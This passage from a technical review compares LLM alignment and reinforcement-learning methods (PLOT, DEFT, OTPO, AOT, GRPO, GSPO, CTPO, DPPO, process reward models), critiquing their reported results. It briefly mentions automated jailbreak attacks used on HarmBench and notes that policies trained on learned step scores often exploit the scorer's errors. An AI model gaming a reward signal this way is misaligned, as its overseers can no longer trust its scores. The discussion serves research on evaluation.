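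The lead over DPO is 0.84 percentage points on GSM8K and 0.60 on MATH, or about 8 problems in 1,000 and 30 in 5,000. The sampling error of each score is about 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH. Since both models answered the same problems, the error of the difference depends on how often they disagreed, which the paper doesn't report. If they disagreed on a tenth of the problems, the error of the difference would be about 1.0 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH, and neither lead would be distinguishable from chance.

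The MT-Bench scores rest on far fewer questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes ten questions in each of eight categories, with two turns per question. The rise from 4.05 to 4.50 in reasoning is therefore a total of nine points over 20 ratings, which better answers to one or two questions could produce. Reasoning scores also varied widely in tests of DEFT, even when averaged over three rounds. Adding DEFT to DPO raised the score from 3.70 to 6.29, while adding it to PRO, a method that combines supervised fine-tuning with a ranking loss, lowered it from 4.35 to 3.25.

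The "Humanity" score is almost certainly mislabelled. Zhu, Bai and colleagues define the term as putting human interests first, with empathy, but they take the score from MT-Bench, which has no such category. MT-Bench's eighth category is knowledge of the humanities and social sciences, which DEFT's results also label "Humanity". *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) lists the eight categories in the same order as DEFT, with "Humanities" in that place. The gain from 8.65 to 9.15 is therefore evidence of slightly better answers in the humanities, not of greater empathy.

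The helpfulness result is better supported. A reward model scored answers to 6,240 prompts, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gain of 1.5 points. GPT-4's ratings of 150 answers also show a gain. But a reward model can favour typical wording, which a target built from word frequencies might encourage.

### Stronger evidence on harmlessness

The harmlessness tests cover three models, each with four training methods: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PRO and a transport method called AOT. Zhu, Bai and colleagues trained each combination with and without PLOT. They then tested the models on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, using six automated ways of trying to make a model comply. A separate classifier judged the replies. PLOT lowered the rate of successful attacks in all 72 comparisons. Averaged over the six attacks, the rates for DPO were:

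| Model | DPO | DPO with PLOT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.8% | 14.6% |

They ran each test three times, and most of the reductions exceed the variation between runs. But the repetitions were attacks on the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the model were retrained. The agreement across models and methods partly makes up for this limitation.

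Word counts are also more informative about harmlessness than about the other preferences, because a few words are often enough to recognise a refusal. Zhu, Fang and colleagues found that DEFT, which uses the same token-frequency differences, made models write "sorry" and "cannot" more often and "Sure" less often. Zhu, Bai and colleagues observed more phrases such as "I'm sorry" in PLOT's replies to harmful requests. HarmBench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so it doesn't penalise a model that refuses too much. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary instructions, the untrained model won 17.9% of comparisons, DPO 13.6% and DPO with PLOT 14.1%. Adding PLOT therefore did no visible damage beyond DPO's, but its lead over DPO is less than half the reported standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

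Zhu, Bai and colleagues also varied the loss, using DPO on the smallest model:

| Added to DPO | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.7% |
| DEFT's reward term | 11.5% |
| PLOT with an equal cost for every move | 10.7% |
| PLOT with embedding lengths | 10.3% |

With equal costs, all tokens are equally far apart, so the transport distance is just the total probability that must move. This version kept about 3.0 of the 3.5 points that PLOT gained over DPO. Relationships between tokens can therefore explain only a small part of the improvement, though the embedding lengths helped slightly against all six attacks.

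PLOT was also less sensitive to its strength setting than DEFT. When the setting varied from 50% to 150% of its best value, one kind of attack succeeded 4.1% to 4.6% of the time with PLOT and 5.2% to 6.5% with DEFT. PLOT increased training time by only 2.7%, to just over eight minutes.

Zhu, Bai and colleagues also tested two standard divergences in place of optimal transport. The Jensen–Shannon divergence reduced attack success less than PLOT did, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence produced infinite values. Step 2 always sets the target of at least one token to exactly zero, which makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the target infinite for a vocabulary of any size. Zhu, Bai and colleagues instead attribute the infinite values to the tiny probabilities in a large vocabulary. Adding a small constant to the target would have allowed a fair comparison.

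None of these tests replaces the target. The published formula produces an almost uniform target, so the natural control is to train the model on a perfectly uniform one, or on one with the frequency differences shuffled among the tokens. If the model became just as hard to attack, the gain would come from spreading out its probabilities rather than from the preferences in the data.

### DEFT, AOT and a transport method for weighting tokens

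DEFT uses the frequency differences without turning them into a distribution. It rewards the model for

$$\mathcal R=\sum_i d_i\,\overline{\log\pi_\theta(i)},$$

where the bar denotes the average over the positions of a response. Before a model's scores become probabilities, this reward pushes each token's score in proportion to $d_i$, whatever the preceding text, because the differences sum to zero and the normalising term cancels. DEFT therefore gives the word "sorry" the same nudge everywhere.

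It also uses $\mathcal R$ to select data, keeping the 5% of examples with the lowest values. Most of the benefit comes from this selection. In tests with Llama3-8B on helpfulness and harmlessness, plain DPO had a reward-model score of 70.6, the selected data alone raised it to 72.4, and adding the reward term brought it to 72.7. With PRO, the reported scores for the reward term alone match plain PRO on every measure, so either the term had no effect or the paper repeats the baseline by mistake. Selecting data cut training time from about 49 hours to just over three.

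*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) applies optimal transport within a preference pair. Its method, OTPO, matches tokens of the chosen response with tokens of the rejected one and uses the transport plan to weight DPO's token log-ratios. OTPO compares hidden states, which depend on the preceding text, so it can distinguish "if rain then wet" from its reverse. However, it gives more weight to tokens on which the two responses agree, so for two solutions that differ in one faulty step, it would emphasise the shared lines over the mistake. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, OTPO won 53.4% of comparisons, DPO won 48.1%, and a version that gave both responses the same total weight, spread evenly over their tokens, won 52.6%. The transport plan therefore accounts for less than a point of the gain.

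AOT (alignment via optimal transport) scores whole responses, and its loss is "global" in the sense that it compares those scores across a batch. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same score as DPO, a response's summed log-ratio. The version for unpaired data sorts the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in a batch separately, then matches the two lists in order from lowest to highest. The loss penalises every match in which the chosen score doesn't exceed the rejected score by enough.

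Matching by rank can hide an error on a single prompt. Suppose the chosen response scores 0 and the rejected one 2 on one prompt, and they score 3 and −1 on another. The sorted scores are 0 and 3 for the chosen responses and −1 and 2 for the rejected ones, so each chosen score is 1 higher than the rejected score it is matched with, even though the model scores the rejected response higher on the first prompt. A second version, for paired data, sorts each pair's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses and compares the sorted gaps with the reference model's.

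AOT's score uses the probability of the complete response, so it depends on word order, unlike PLOT's target. Like DPO, AOT doesn't specify how the score is divided among the tokens. Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B on UltraFeedback. The two versions of AOT won 29.9% and 31.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 27.4% for DPO. On GSM8K they scored 53.1% and 51.8%, against 52.0% for DPO. Comparing whole responses across a batch therefore improved chat but brought no measurable gain in mathematics.

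## Should reinforcement learning correct single tokens or whole responses?

The methods in the last three sections learn mostly from responses that have already been collected. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new ones during training. The token-level and response-level gradients are the same when every sample comes from the current policy, as the REINFORCE derivation showed. In practice, the samples usually come from a slightly older version of the policy, and the designer has to decide whether to correct for this token by token or for the response as a whole. Researchers have argued about that choice since July 2025. It clearly affects training stability, but the evidence that it affects final accuracy is thinner and comes mostly from competition mathematics.

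### How PPO, RLOO and GRPO work

The value model in PPO (2017) predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. A token's advantage depends on how that prediction changes once the token is added, so a good value model could mark "Every" as a risky opening before any contradiction appears. But the value model is usually about as large as the policy, and its predictions are harder to get right for long responses. Zheng, Lin and colleagues left PPO out of their study because they had found no general way to train a reliable value model.

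RLOO and GRPO instead compare responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses, GRPO gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage $A_i$, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the railway example, with one consistent answer and three contradictory ones, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantage is 1.73 for the consistent answer and −0.58 for each contradictory one. RLOO gave 1 and −0.33, so for a single prompt the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor.

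Writing long responses is slow. Developers therefore generate a large batch at once, split it into mini-batches and update the model after each. From the second update onwards, the responses come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Importance sampling corrects for this by reweighting them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\Big]$$

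Suppose there are only two possible answers, a consistent one with a reward of 1 and an inconsistent one with a reward of 0. If the old policy gave the consistent answer 25% of the time and the current policy gives it 50% of the time, each consistent sample from the old policy has a weight of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. The weighted average reward is then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is the current policy's expected reward.

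GRPO applies the idea to each token separately. Writing $\rho_{i,t}$ for the current probability of token $t$ in response $i$ divided by its old probability, the objective is

$$\mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\Big].$$

Taking the minimum makes the clipping one-sided. With an advantage of +1, an upper limit of 1.2 and a ratio of 1.5, the smaller term is the constant 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. With an advantage of −1 and the same ratio, the smaller term is −1.5, so training can still lower the token's probability.

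### Four importance ratios

Only the ratio for the complete response makes the equation above exact. It is the product of the token ratios, and GRPO, GSPO and CTPO (cumulative token policy optimisation) each replace it with something else. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, introduced CTPO and compared the four options. Here they are for a response whose three tokens have ratios of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, and for one of 1,000 tokens that have each become 1% more likely:

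| Ratio | Three tokens | 1,000 tokens at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's own (GRPO) | 1.2, 0.9, 1.5 | 1.01 throughout |
| Product over the response | 1.62 | about 21,000 |
| Geometric mean over the response (GSPO) | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| Product up to each token (CTPO) | 1.2, 1.08, 1.62 | from 1.01 to about 21,000 |

The full product is unbiased (its estimates are right on average), but it is nearly useless on long responses. A single response with a weight of 21,000 would outweigh the rest of the batch.

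Token ratios rarely become extreme, but each one leaves out any change in the probability of the tokens before it. Suppose the old policy began 70% of its railway answers with "Every" and the current one does so only 30% of the time. The ratio for the first word corrects for that change, but the ratios for the tokens in line 5 do not. Contradictions that follow from "Every" are therefore still weighted as if 70% of answers began that way.

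GSPO's geometric mean accounts for every token and stays in a narrow range, but it is also biased because it isn't the quantity that importance sampling requires.

CTPO multiplies the ratios up to and including the current token. Zhang and colleagues prove that this product gives an unbiased gradient and has lower variance than the full product, because the ratios of later tokens add noise without correcting anything at the current position. When the two policies are close and differ by about the same amount at every position, the variance of the full product is $T/t$ times as large, where $T$ is the response length and $t$ is the current token's position. At the tenth token of a 1,000-token response, it is 100 times as large.

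The proof assumes that a token's advantage depends only on the text up to that token. But in their experiments, Zhang and colleagues give every token the advantage of the whole response, which also depends on the text after that token. The old policy generated this later text, and the prefix product doesn't correct for that. With one reward per response, CTPO therefore reduces the bias of token ratios but doesn't remove it, and the full product is the only unbiased choice of the four.

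### GSPO's case for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, base GSPO on the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". They argue that importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, but each token's ratio uses only one draw from the next-token distribution. They conclude that these ratios add noise instead of correcting the distribution, and that the noise builds up over a long response.

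This argument is weaker than presented, because a whole response is also a single draw, from the distribution over responses, and both methods average across the batch. A better objection to GRPO's ratio is that it leaves out the prefix. GSPO's ratio isn't exact importance sampling either, because taking the geometric mean changes the quantity being estimated. Zheng, Liu and colleagues defend the mean on practical grounds, arguing that without it a few tokens could make the ratio swing wildly and responses of different lengths would need different clipping limits.

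"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO by training a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with each method, dividing each batch into four mini-batches. The tests were competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces. GSPO's limits on the probability ratio were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, while GRPO's were tuned to 0.2 below and 0.27 above. GSPO reached higher training rewards and benchmark scores with the same amount of computation. The paper reports these results only as curves.

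The limits are so different because an average over many tokens moves much less than a single ratio. With a positive advantage, GRPO would clip only the third token of the three-token response and nothing in the 1,000-token one. GSPO would exclude both responses. Over 1,000 tokens, its limits let the probability of the response rise by 49% or fall by 26%. Over 10,000 tokens, they let it rise 55-fold or fall 20-fold. GSPO therefore limits the average change per token much more consistently than the change in the probability of the whole response.

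GSPO clipped roughly a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet it learned faster. Zheng, Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. Stricter clipping may also have helped, since GSPO changes the weights, the unit of clipping and the strictness of clipping at once. They report that adjusting the clipping ranges didn't close the gap in the share of clipped tokens, but that doesn't show which change improved learning.

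Their strongest evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a few of their component networks, called experts, for each token. After each update to one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response changed, which made the token ratios jump. GRPO then needed Routing Replay to train properly, while GSPO did not. This technique stores the old policy's choice of experts and reuses it when computing the ratios.

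This is because averaging cancels out changes in opposite directions. If half the token ratios are 1.1 and the other half are 0.91, GRPO weights some tokens about a fifth more than others, while the geometric mean is almost exactly 1. Without an opposing change, a single token that becomes five times as likely in a 1,000-token response raises the mean to 1.0016, four times as far above 1 as the upper limit allows.

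A method can correct by response and still assign credit by token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues also describe GSPO-token, which keeps the response-level ratio but lets each token have its own advantage. If all the advantages in a response are equal, GSPO-token has the same gradient as GSPO.

### The token objective as an approximation

Five months later, much of the same team, with the same lead author, published a defence of token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues start from the exact product and write each token ratio as $1+\delta_t$. If the changes are small, the products of two or more $\delta$ terms hardly matter:

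$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

Multiplying by the reward and differentiating the right-hand side gives REINFORCE with a separate ratio for each token. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the objective for the complete response, and a mismatch between the unit of reward and the unit of optimisation is not an error in itself. What matters is how far the policy has moved:

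| Token ratios | Exact product | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.9, 1.5 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 tokens at 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.100 |
| 1,000 tokens at 1.001 | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 tokens at 1.01 | about 21,000 | 11 |

The policy can appear to have moved for two reasons. The first is staleness, which results from updating the model several times on one batch. Second, developers generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. These programs give slightly different probabilities for the same model, and in a mixture-of-experts model a tiny difference can activate different experts. So even in on-policy training, the ratios equal 1 only if both programs give the same probabilities.

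To test the theory, Zheng, Lin and colleagues built MiniRL, which is REINFORCE with token ratios, a group-mean baseline and clipping. They trained a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 4,096 mathematics problems and measured accuracy on 90 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. They made the test harder by generating responses in 8-bit arithmetic while training in 16-bit, which widens the gap between the programs. With one update per batch:

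- MiniRL was the most stable version and scored highest.
- Without the ratio that corrects for the two programs, training soon collapsed.
- Dividing each response's loss by its length kept training stable but lowered accuracy.

Training that used each batch for two, four or eight updates needed both clipping and Routing Replay. The simpler form of replay, which reuses the experts selected in the training program, worked better at two updates. At four and eight, only the form that reuses the experts from the generating program kept training stable. The drawback of both forms is that the model trains with experts it wouldn't otherwise have used.

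These experiments totalled hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, unusually large for a published comparison. They show that token ratios can work well on the kind of model GSPO was designed for. Zheng, Lin and colleagues left clipping by response to future work, so the experiments don't show whether token ratios work better than GSPO.

### Are the importance weights needed at all?

These methods use the ratio both to weight the gradient and to decide when to clip. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested removing the weights while keeping the clipping. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, this made almost no difference, even when the samples were several updates old. Plain REINFORCE, with neither weights nor clipping, collapsed.

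They did the same to GSPO, using Qwen3-30B-A3B on a larger set of mathematics problems. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. They describe this result as preliminary, but it is unsurprising because their limits on the weights were 0.9994 and 1.0008, and multiplying a gradient by a number in that range barely changes it. A response that has moved against its advantage can have a weight outside that range, but few are likely to be far outside it, so in practice GSPO is mainly a rule for deciding which responses to leave out.

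The weights matter more when the samples come from a very different policy. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers that have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, which the old policy gives 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.58. Without weights, each answer's push is its old probability times its advantage:

- −0.174 for the worst answer;
- +0.132 for the second-best;
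- +0.042 for the best.

The second-best answer is reinforced three times as strongly as the best one only because it was more common, and repeated training on this data converges on that answer. Importance weights would replace the old probabilities with the current ones and remove this advantage. Yao and colleagues use the example to argue for other safeguards, such as limiting updates or giving more weight to samples with high rewards.

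This is consistent with the collapse that Zheng, Lin and colleagues saw when they removed a ratio. Their ratio corrected for a deliberately large gap between two programs, and clipping against the training program's own probabilities would not have detected that gap.

Yao and colleagues also found that widening the limits from 0.2 on both sides to 0.6 below and 2.0 above sped up training on GSM8K without making it unstable, except when the model was trained only on samples from the initial model. Increasing the learning rate under the usual limits didn't have the same effect.

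### What should the limits restrict?

A trust region is the range of policies close enough to the old one for updates from its samples to be reliable. PPO and GRPO define it by limiting the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) objects that this ratio depends too much on how likely the token was to begin with. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, which exceeds any usual limit, though only about 1% of the probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, but its ratio of 0.81 is just inside a lower limit of 0.8.

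Their method, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation), still works token by token. It blocks an update if the token's probability has already moved too far in absolute terms and the update would move it further. They first tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1,460 problems that the model could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve all of them. DPPO came close, while MiniRL and CISPO collapsed. CISPO caps the token ratios used as weights but never blocks an update.

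Qi and colleagues traced the collapses to very few tokens. They took an unstable method that had no limits and blocked only the updates where a token came from a response with a negative advantage and its probability had fallen by more than 0.5. At most 0.5% of updates met this condition, but blocking them stabilised training. They suggest that penalising a token to which the model assigns high probability damages the model's existing knowledge. This fits GRPO's crude credit assignment, which applies a wrong answer's negative advantage even to its correct lines, where the model is often confident.

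The result also depended on which old probabilities Qi and colleagues compared with the current policy. Training stayed stable when they used the probabilities from the program that generated the responses. MiniRL uses probabilities recalculated by the training program, and when the researchers switched DPPO to these, it collapsed too.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, DPPO without replay did better on AIME problems than GRPO and CISPO with replay. Correcting whole responses is therefore not the only way to avoid the problem of changing experts. However, Qi and colleagues' comparisons did not include GSPO, so they don't show whether DPPO or GSPO is better.

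DPPO also raised a reward model's score faster than GRPO, and to a higher level, on general chat and on the Anthropic HH preference data. This is the only test here outside mathematics and tool use that bears on human preferences, and it measures how well the method increases the reward, regardless of what that reward leaves out.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that one bad token makes the rest of the response unreliable, so training should drop the whole response. Their method computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and current next-token distributions at every position and excludes any response whose largest divergence exceeds a threshold.

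They support this with a bound on the error of the token-level approximation. For a response of 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound is 1,677, which they call vacuous because the maximum reward is 1. With some further assumptions about how the policies differ, their own bound is 4.1. This also exceeds the maximum reward, so it is vacuous by the same standard, although they describe it as non-vacuous. Under the same assumptions, their bound falls below 1 only for responses shorter than 1,000 tokens.

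The guarantee also requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every text that the old policy could produce. When that condition holds, no responses are dropped, so the guarantee doesn't depend on dropping them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer applies if some responses exceed the threshold, and they recommend using the share of accepted responses as a warning sign. They offer a second guarantee without this condition, but it weakens as the share of dropped responses grows.

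Their method kept training stable on Qwen3-8B-Base, while PPO's clipping made training less stable than using token ratios without clipping. One reason may be that the clipping rule is one-sided. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the generating program gave it 0.001, the ratio is 900, and GRPO doesn't clip it when the advantage is negative. The token then gets a very large update, even though the ratio may come from numerical error.

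Dropping whole responses disproportionately removes long chains of reasoning, where distant parts most need to fit together. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, training loses about 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. Li and colleagues point out this bias and propose versions that adjust for length.

### DAPO, Dr. GRPO and training on selected tokens

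Two popular variants of GRPO keep its token ratios and change other parts. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, and replaces prompts whose responses all get the same reward, since those responses have advantages of zero. The higher limit is meant to let rare tokens gain more probability. Under a limit of 1.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, whereas a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1.

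Dr. GRPO removes two divisions, one by the length of the response and one by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The second changes how much each prompt counts. With 16 responses, the standard deviation is 0.24 if one is correct and 0.50 if eight are. Dividing by it therefore doubles the weight of a prompt that the model almost always fails, relative to one it solves half the time.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues found lower accuracy with division by length, which supports Dr. GRPO's first change. The result also counts against GSPO and CTPO as published, because both divide by length. DAPO's average over tokens has weaker support. Yao and colleagues note that their theory offers some justification for it, but they didn't test it.

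Other researchers go further and train on only some of the tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) ranked tokens by entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probability was spread across possible next tokens, and used only the top 20% for training. Compared with training on all tokens, accuracy was about the same for Qwen3-8B and about 11 percentage points higher on AIME 2025 for Qwen3-32B. High-entropy tokens often occur where an argument could go in different directions, such as the choice between "Every" and "Almost every". The reward still applied to the complete response, so the method limits which tokens receive credit but doesn't evaluate individual steps.

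Qi and colleagues found a link between these tokens and clipping. In training runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most of the tokens that GRPO clipped had probabilities below 0.15, and many had high entropy. Removing the clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made learning considerably faster. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but then the model's outputs lost their variety and its reward fell. Removing only the upper limit, an extreme form of DAPO's change, helped little.

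### Stability and final accuracy

A method that collapses halfway through training will have a low final score, so another method may beat it only because it remained stable. In the experiments by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, runs with one, two, four or eight updates per batch reached similar peak accuracy once they were stable. Stability alone wasn't enough to reach that accuracy, because the version that divided by length was stable but scored lower.

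Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of final accuracy. They trained two Qwen3 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and let them write and run Python code as they worked. The scores are averages over four competitions, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| GRPO | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| GSPO | 47.7% | 55.5% |
| CTPO with fixed limits | – | 55.7% |
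| CTPO | 51.4% | 58.8% |

The advantage of correcting whole responses is not consistent even within this paper. GSPO leads GRPO by 4.5 points on the smaller model but by only 0.9 on the larger one, where it scores 5.5 points lower than GRPO on HMMT 2025, one of the four competitions.

CTPO's lead on the larger model comes mainly from its clipping. The spread of the prefix product's logarithm tends to grow with the square root of the token's position, so fixed limits clip up to 20% of late tokens and almost no early ones. CTPO widens its limits at the same rate, which kept the clipped share at about 5–10% throughout. With fixed limits, the prefix product was only 0.2 points ahead of GSPO. Widening the limits added 3.1 points, and three quarters of that came from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 55.5% to 65.0%, or about three of the 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training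 runs, and chance variation between runs could produce a difference of this size.

A larger comparison also suggests that the unit of correction is not the main cause. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted curves to accuracy as computation grew, to distinguish methods that learn faster from methods that level off higher. GSPO and CISPO both levelled off higher than DAPO's loss, and they chose CISPO for their training recipe, ScaleRL. Since CISPO uses token ratios and GSPO uses a ratio for the whole response, the unit of correction cannot explain why both did better than DAPO.

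## Do rewards for reasoning steps beat rewards for the final answer?

When a solution fails, GRPO lowers the probability of nearly every token in it, including those in its correct lines. Process rewards are meant to prevent this by scoring each reasoning step. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a network that rates the latest step given the problem and the solution so far. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several finished answers or to train the model that writes them. Step scores have usually beaten final-answer scores at picking answers, but the results in training are mixed. The clearest training gains come from methods that derive each step's credit from checks of the final answer, while models trained directly on a learned step score have often exploited its errors.

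### Three sources of step scores

The most direct way to get labels for reasoning steps is to ask people. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators a school math problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing it. They labelled every step before the first major mistake "correct" and the rest "incorrect". After cleaning the data, they had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

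A cheaper source is sampled continuations, also called Monte Carlo estimation. A program cuts a solution after each step, lets a model finish it several times from there, and checks the final answers. The share that succeed estimates the value of the unfinished solution, meaning the chance that this model will get the right answer from that point. With eight continuations from each point, the results might be:

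| Starting from | Successes | Estimated value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the problem | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | – |
| step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | 0 |
| step 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | 0 |
| step 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.625 |

The solution went wrong at step 3, and the method found this without a person reading it. The estimates are noisy, but the last change was a drop of 0.625 with a standard error of about 0.19, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A drop from six successes to five could easily be chance. The method also takes a lot of compute, since a solution with ten steps needs 80 continuations.

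How a developer turns these counts into labels matters. Math-Shepherd (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) has a "hard" version that marks a step as good if any continuation succeeds, so it would mark step 3 as good because of its one success. The "soft" version uses the fraction of continuations that succeed as the label. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) also trains its scorer to predict this fraction.

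An incorrect step can have a high value if the model usually corrects the error later. A correct step can lower the value if it leads into difficult algebra. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's expected contribution to the answer from labels for its local correctness.

A third source of step labels is a learned model. Most process reward models are trained on human labels or sampled continuations, but *AutoPSV* (2024) labels steps without either. It trains a verifier to predict from an unfinished solution whether the final answer will be right, then measures how much the verifier's confidence changes from one step to the next. A fall from 0.75 to 0.125 at step 3 is a relative drop of 83%, which would mark that step as the first error under any reasonable threshold. This avoids the computation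 needed for sampling, but the verifier's mistakes carry over into the step labels.

### Picking the best finished answer

Uesato and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model write 96 solutions to each GSM8K test problem, then used a scorer to choose among them. They trained one scorer on final answers alone, labelling every step by whether its solution ended correctly, and another on human labels of the steps. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the outcome-trained scorer and 14.1% with the step-trained scorer, compared with 22.3% for a majority vote. Each figure has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so the human labels made no measurable difference to final answers.

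They also measured how often a solution with the right answer contained a reasoning mistake. This fell from 11.4% with a majority vote to 4.4% with the outcome-trained scorer and 3.5% with the step-trained one. These rates come from 200 problems per model and depend heavily on the annotators. The 3.5% becomes 0.5% if an error counts only when both raters mark it, and 6.5% if one rater is enough.

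The two scorers were more alike than one might expect from their names. The step-trained scorer started from the outcome-trained scorer's parameters. The outcome-trained scorer's predictions also matched human step labels better than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues caution that this closer match to step labels may be specific to GSM8K, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

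Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with harder problems and far more labels. They collected about 800,000 human step labels and trained scorers based on GPT-4. When choosing among 1,860 solutions to each competition mathematics problem, the step-trained scorer picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems and the outcome-trained scorer for 72.4%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement at about 8%, in relative terms, and estimates that it was equivalent to using about eight times as much training compute. The two scorers had learned from different sets of solutions, so the labels weren't the only difference, but a smaller controlled experiment by Lightman and colleagues also favoured step labels.

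Math-Shepherd showed that sampled continuations could replace the annotators. Liu and colleagues list its results on 500 competition problems, with 256 candidate solutions for each:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.3% | 47.0% |

Each score has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, so the agreement between the three rows is stronger evidence than any single row. The same survey lists leads of 4 to 10 points for process advantage verifiers, a later method. Those figures compare a step-by-step search guided by a process advantage verifier with ordinary selection by an outcome-trained scorer, so they combine the effect of changing the scorer with the effect of adding the search.

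Such gains may not carry over to training. A scorer may overrate an unusual kind of wrong solution, but this does little harm if the policy produces one only once in ten thousand attempts. Training the policy on the score makes such solutions more common, and the scorer is then scoring text unlike any in its own training data.

### Training on step scores

Uesato and colleagues ran this comparison too. They used expert iteration, which samples many solutions, keeps the ones that score best and fine-tunes the model on them. For the step-trained scorer, they sampled 96 candidates for each step and continued from the best. When they started from a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions, training with the step-trained scorer gave a final-answer error rate of 12.9% and a reasoning error rate of 3.8%, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% for the outcome-trained scorer. Human step labels therefore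 lost the slight advantage they had in selection.

A learned scorer did help models that had never been fine-tuned on human-written solutions. When such a model was trained only on whether its final answers were right, 12.4% of its solutions with correct answers contained faulty reasoning. Training on the scorer's ratings instead reduced this to 5.5%. The scorer had itself been trained on whether final answers were right, and it picked the final answers in both cases. For models first fine-tuned on human-written solutions, the rate was 3.7% with training on final answers and 3.4% with training on the scorer's ratings.

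Wang, Li and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B with PPO on Math-Shepherd's step scores. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a scorer trained on final-answer correctness reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so step scoring added about two points over outcome scoring on each test.

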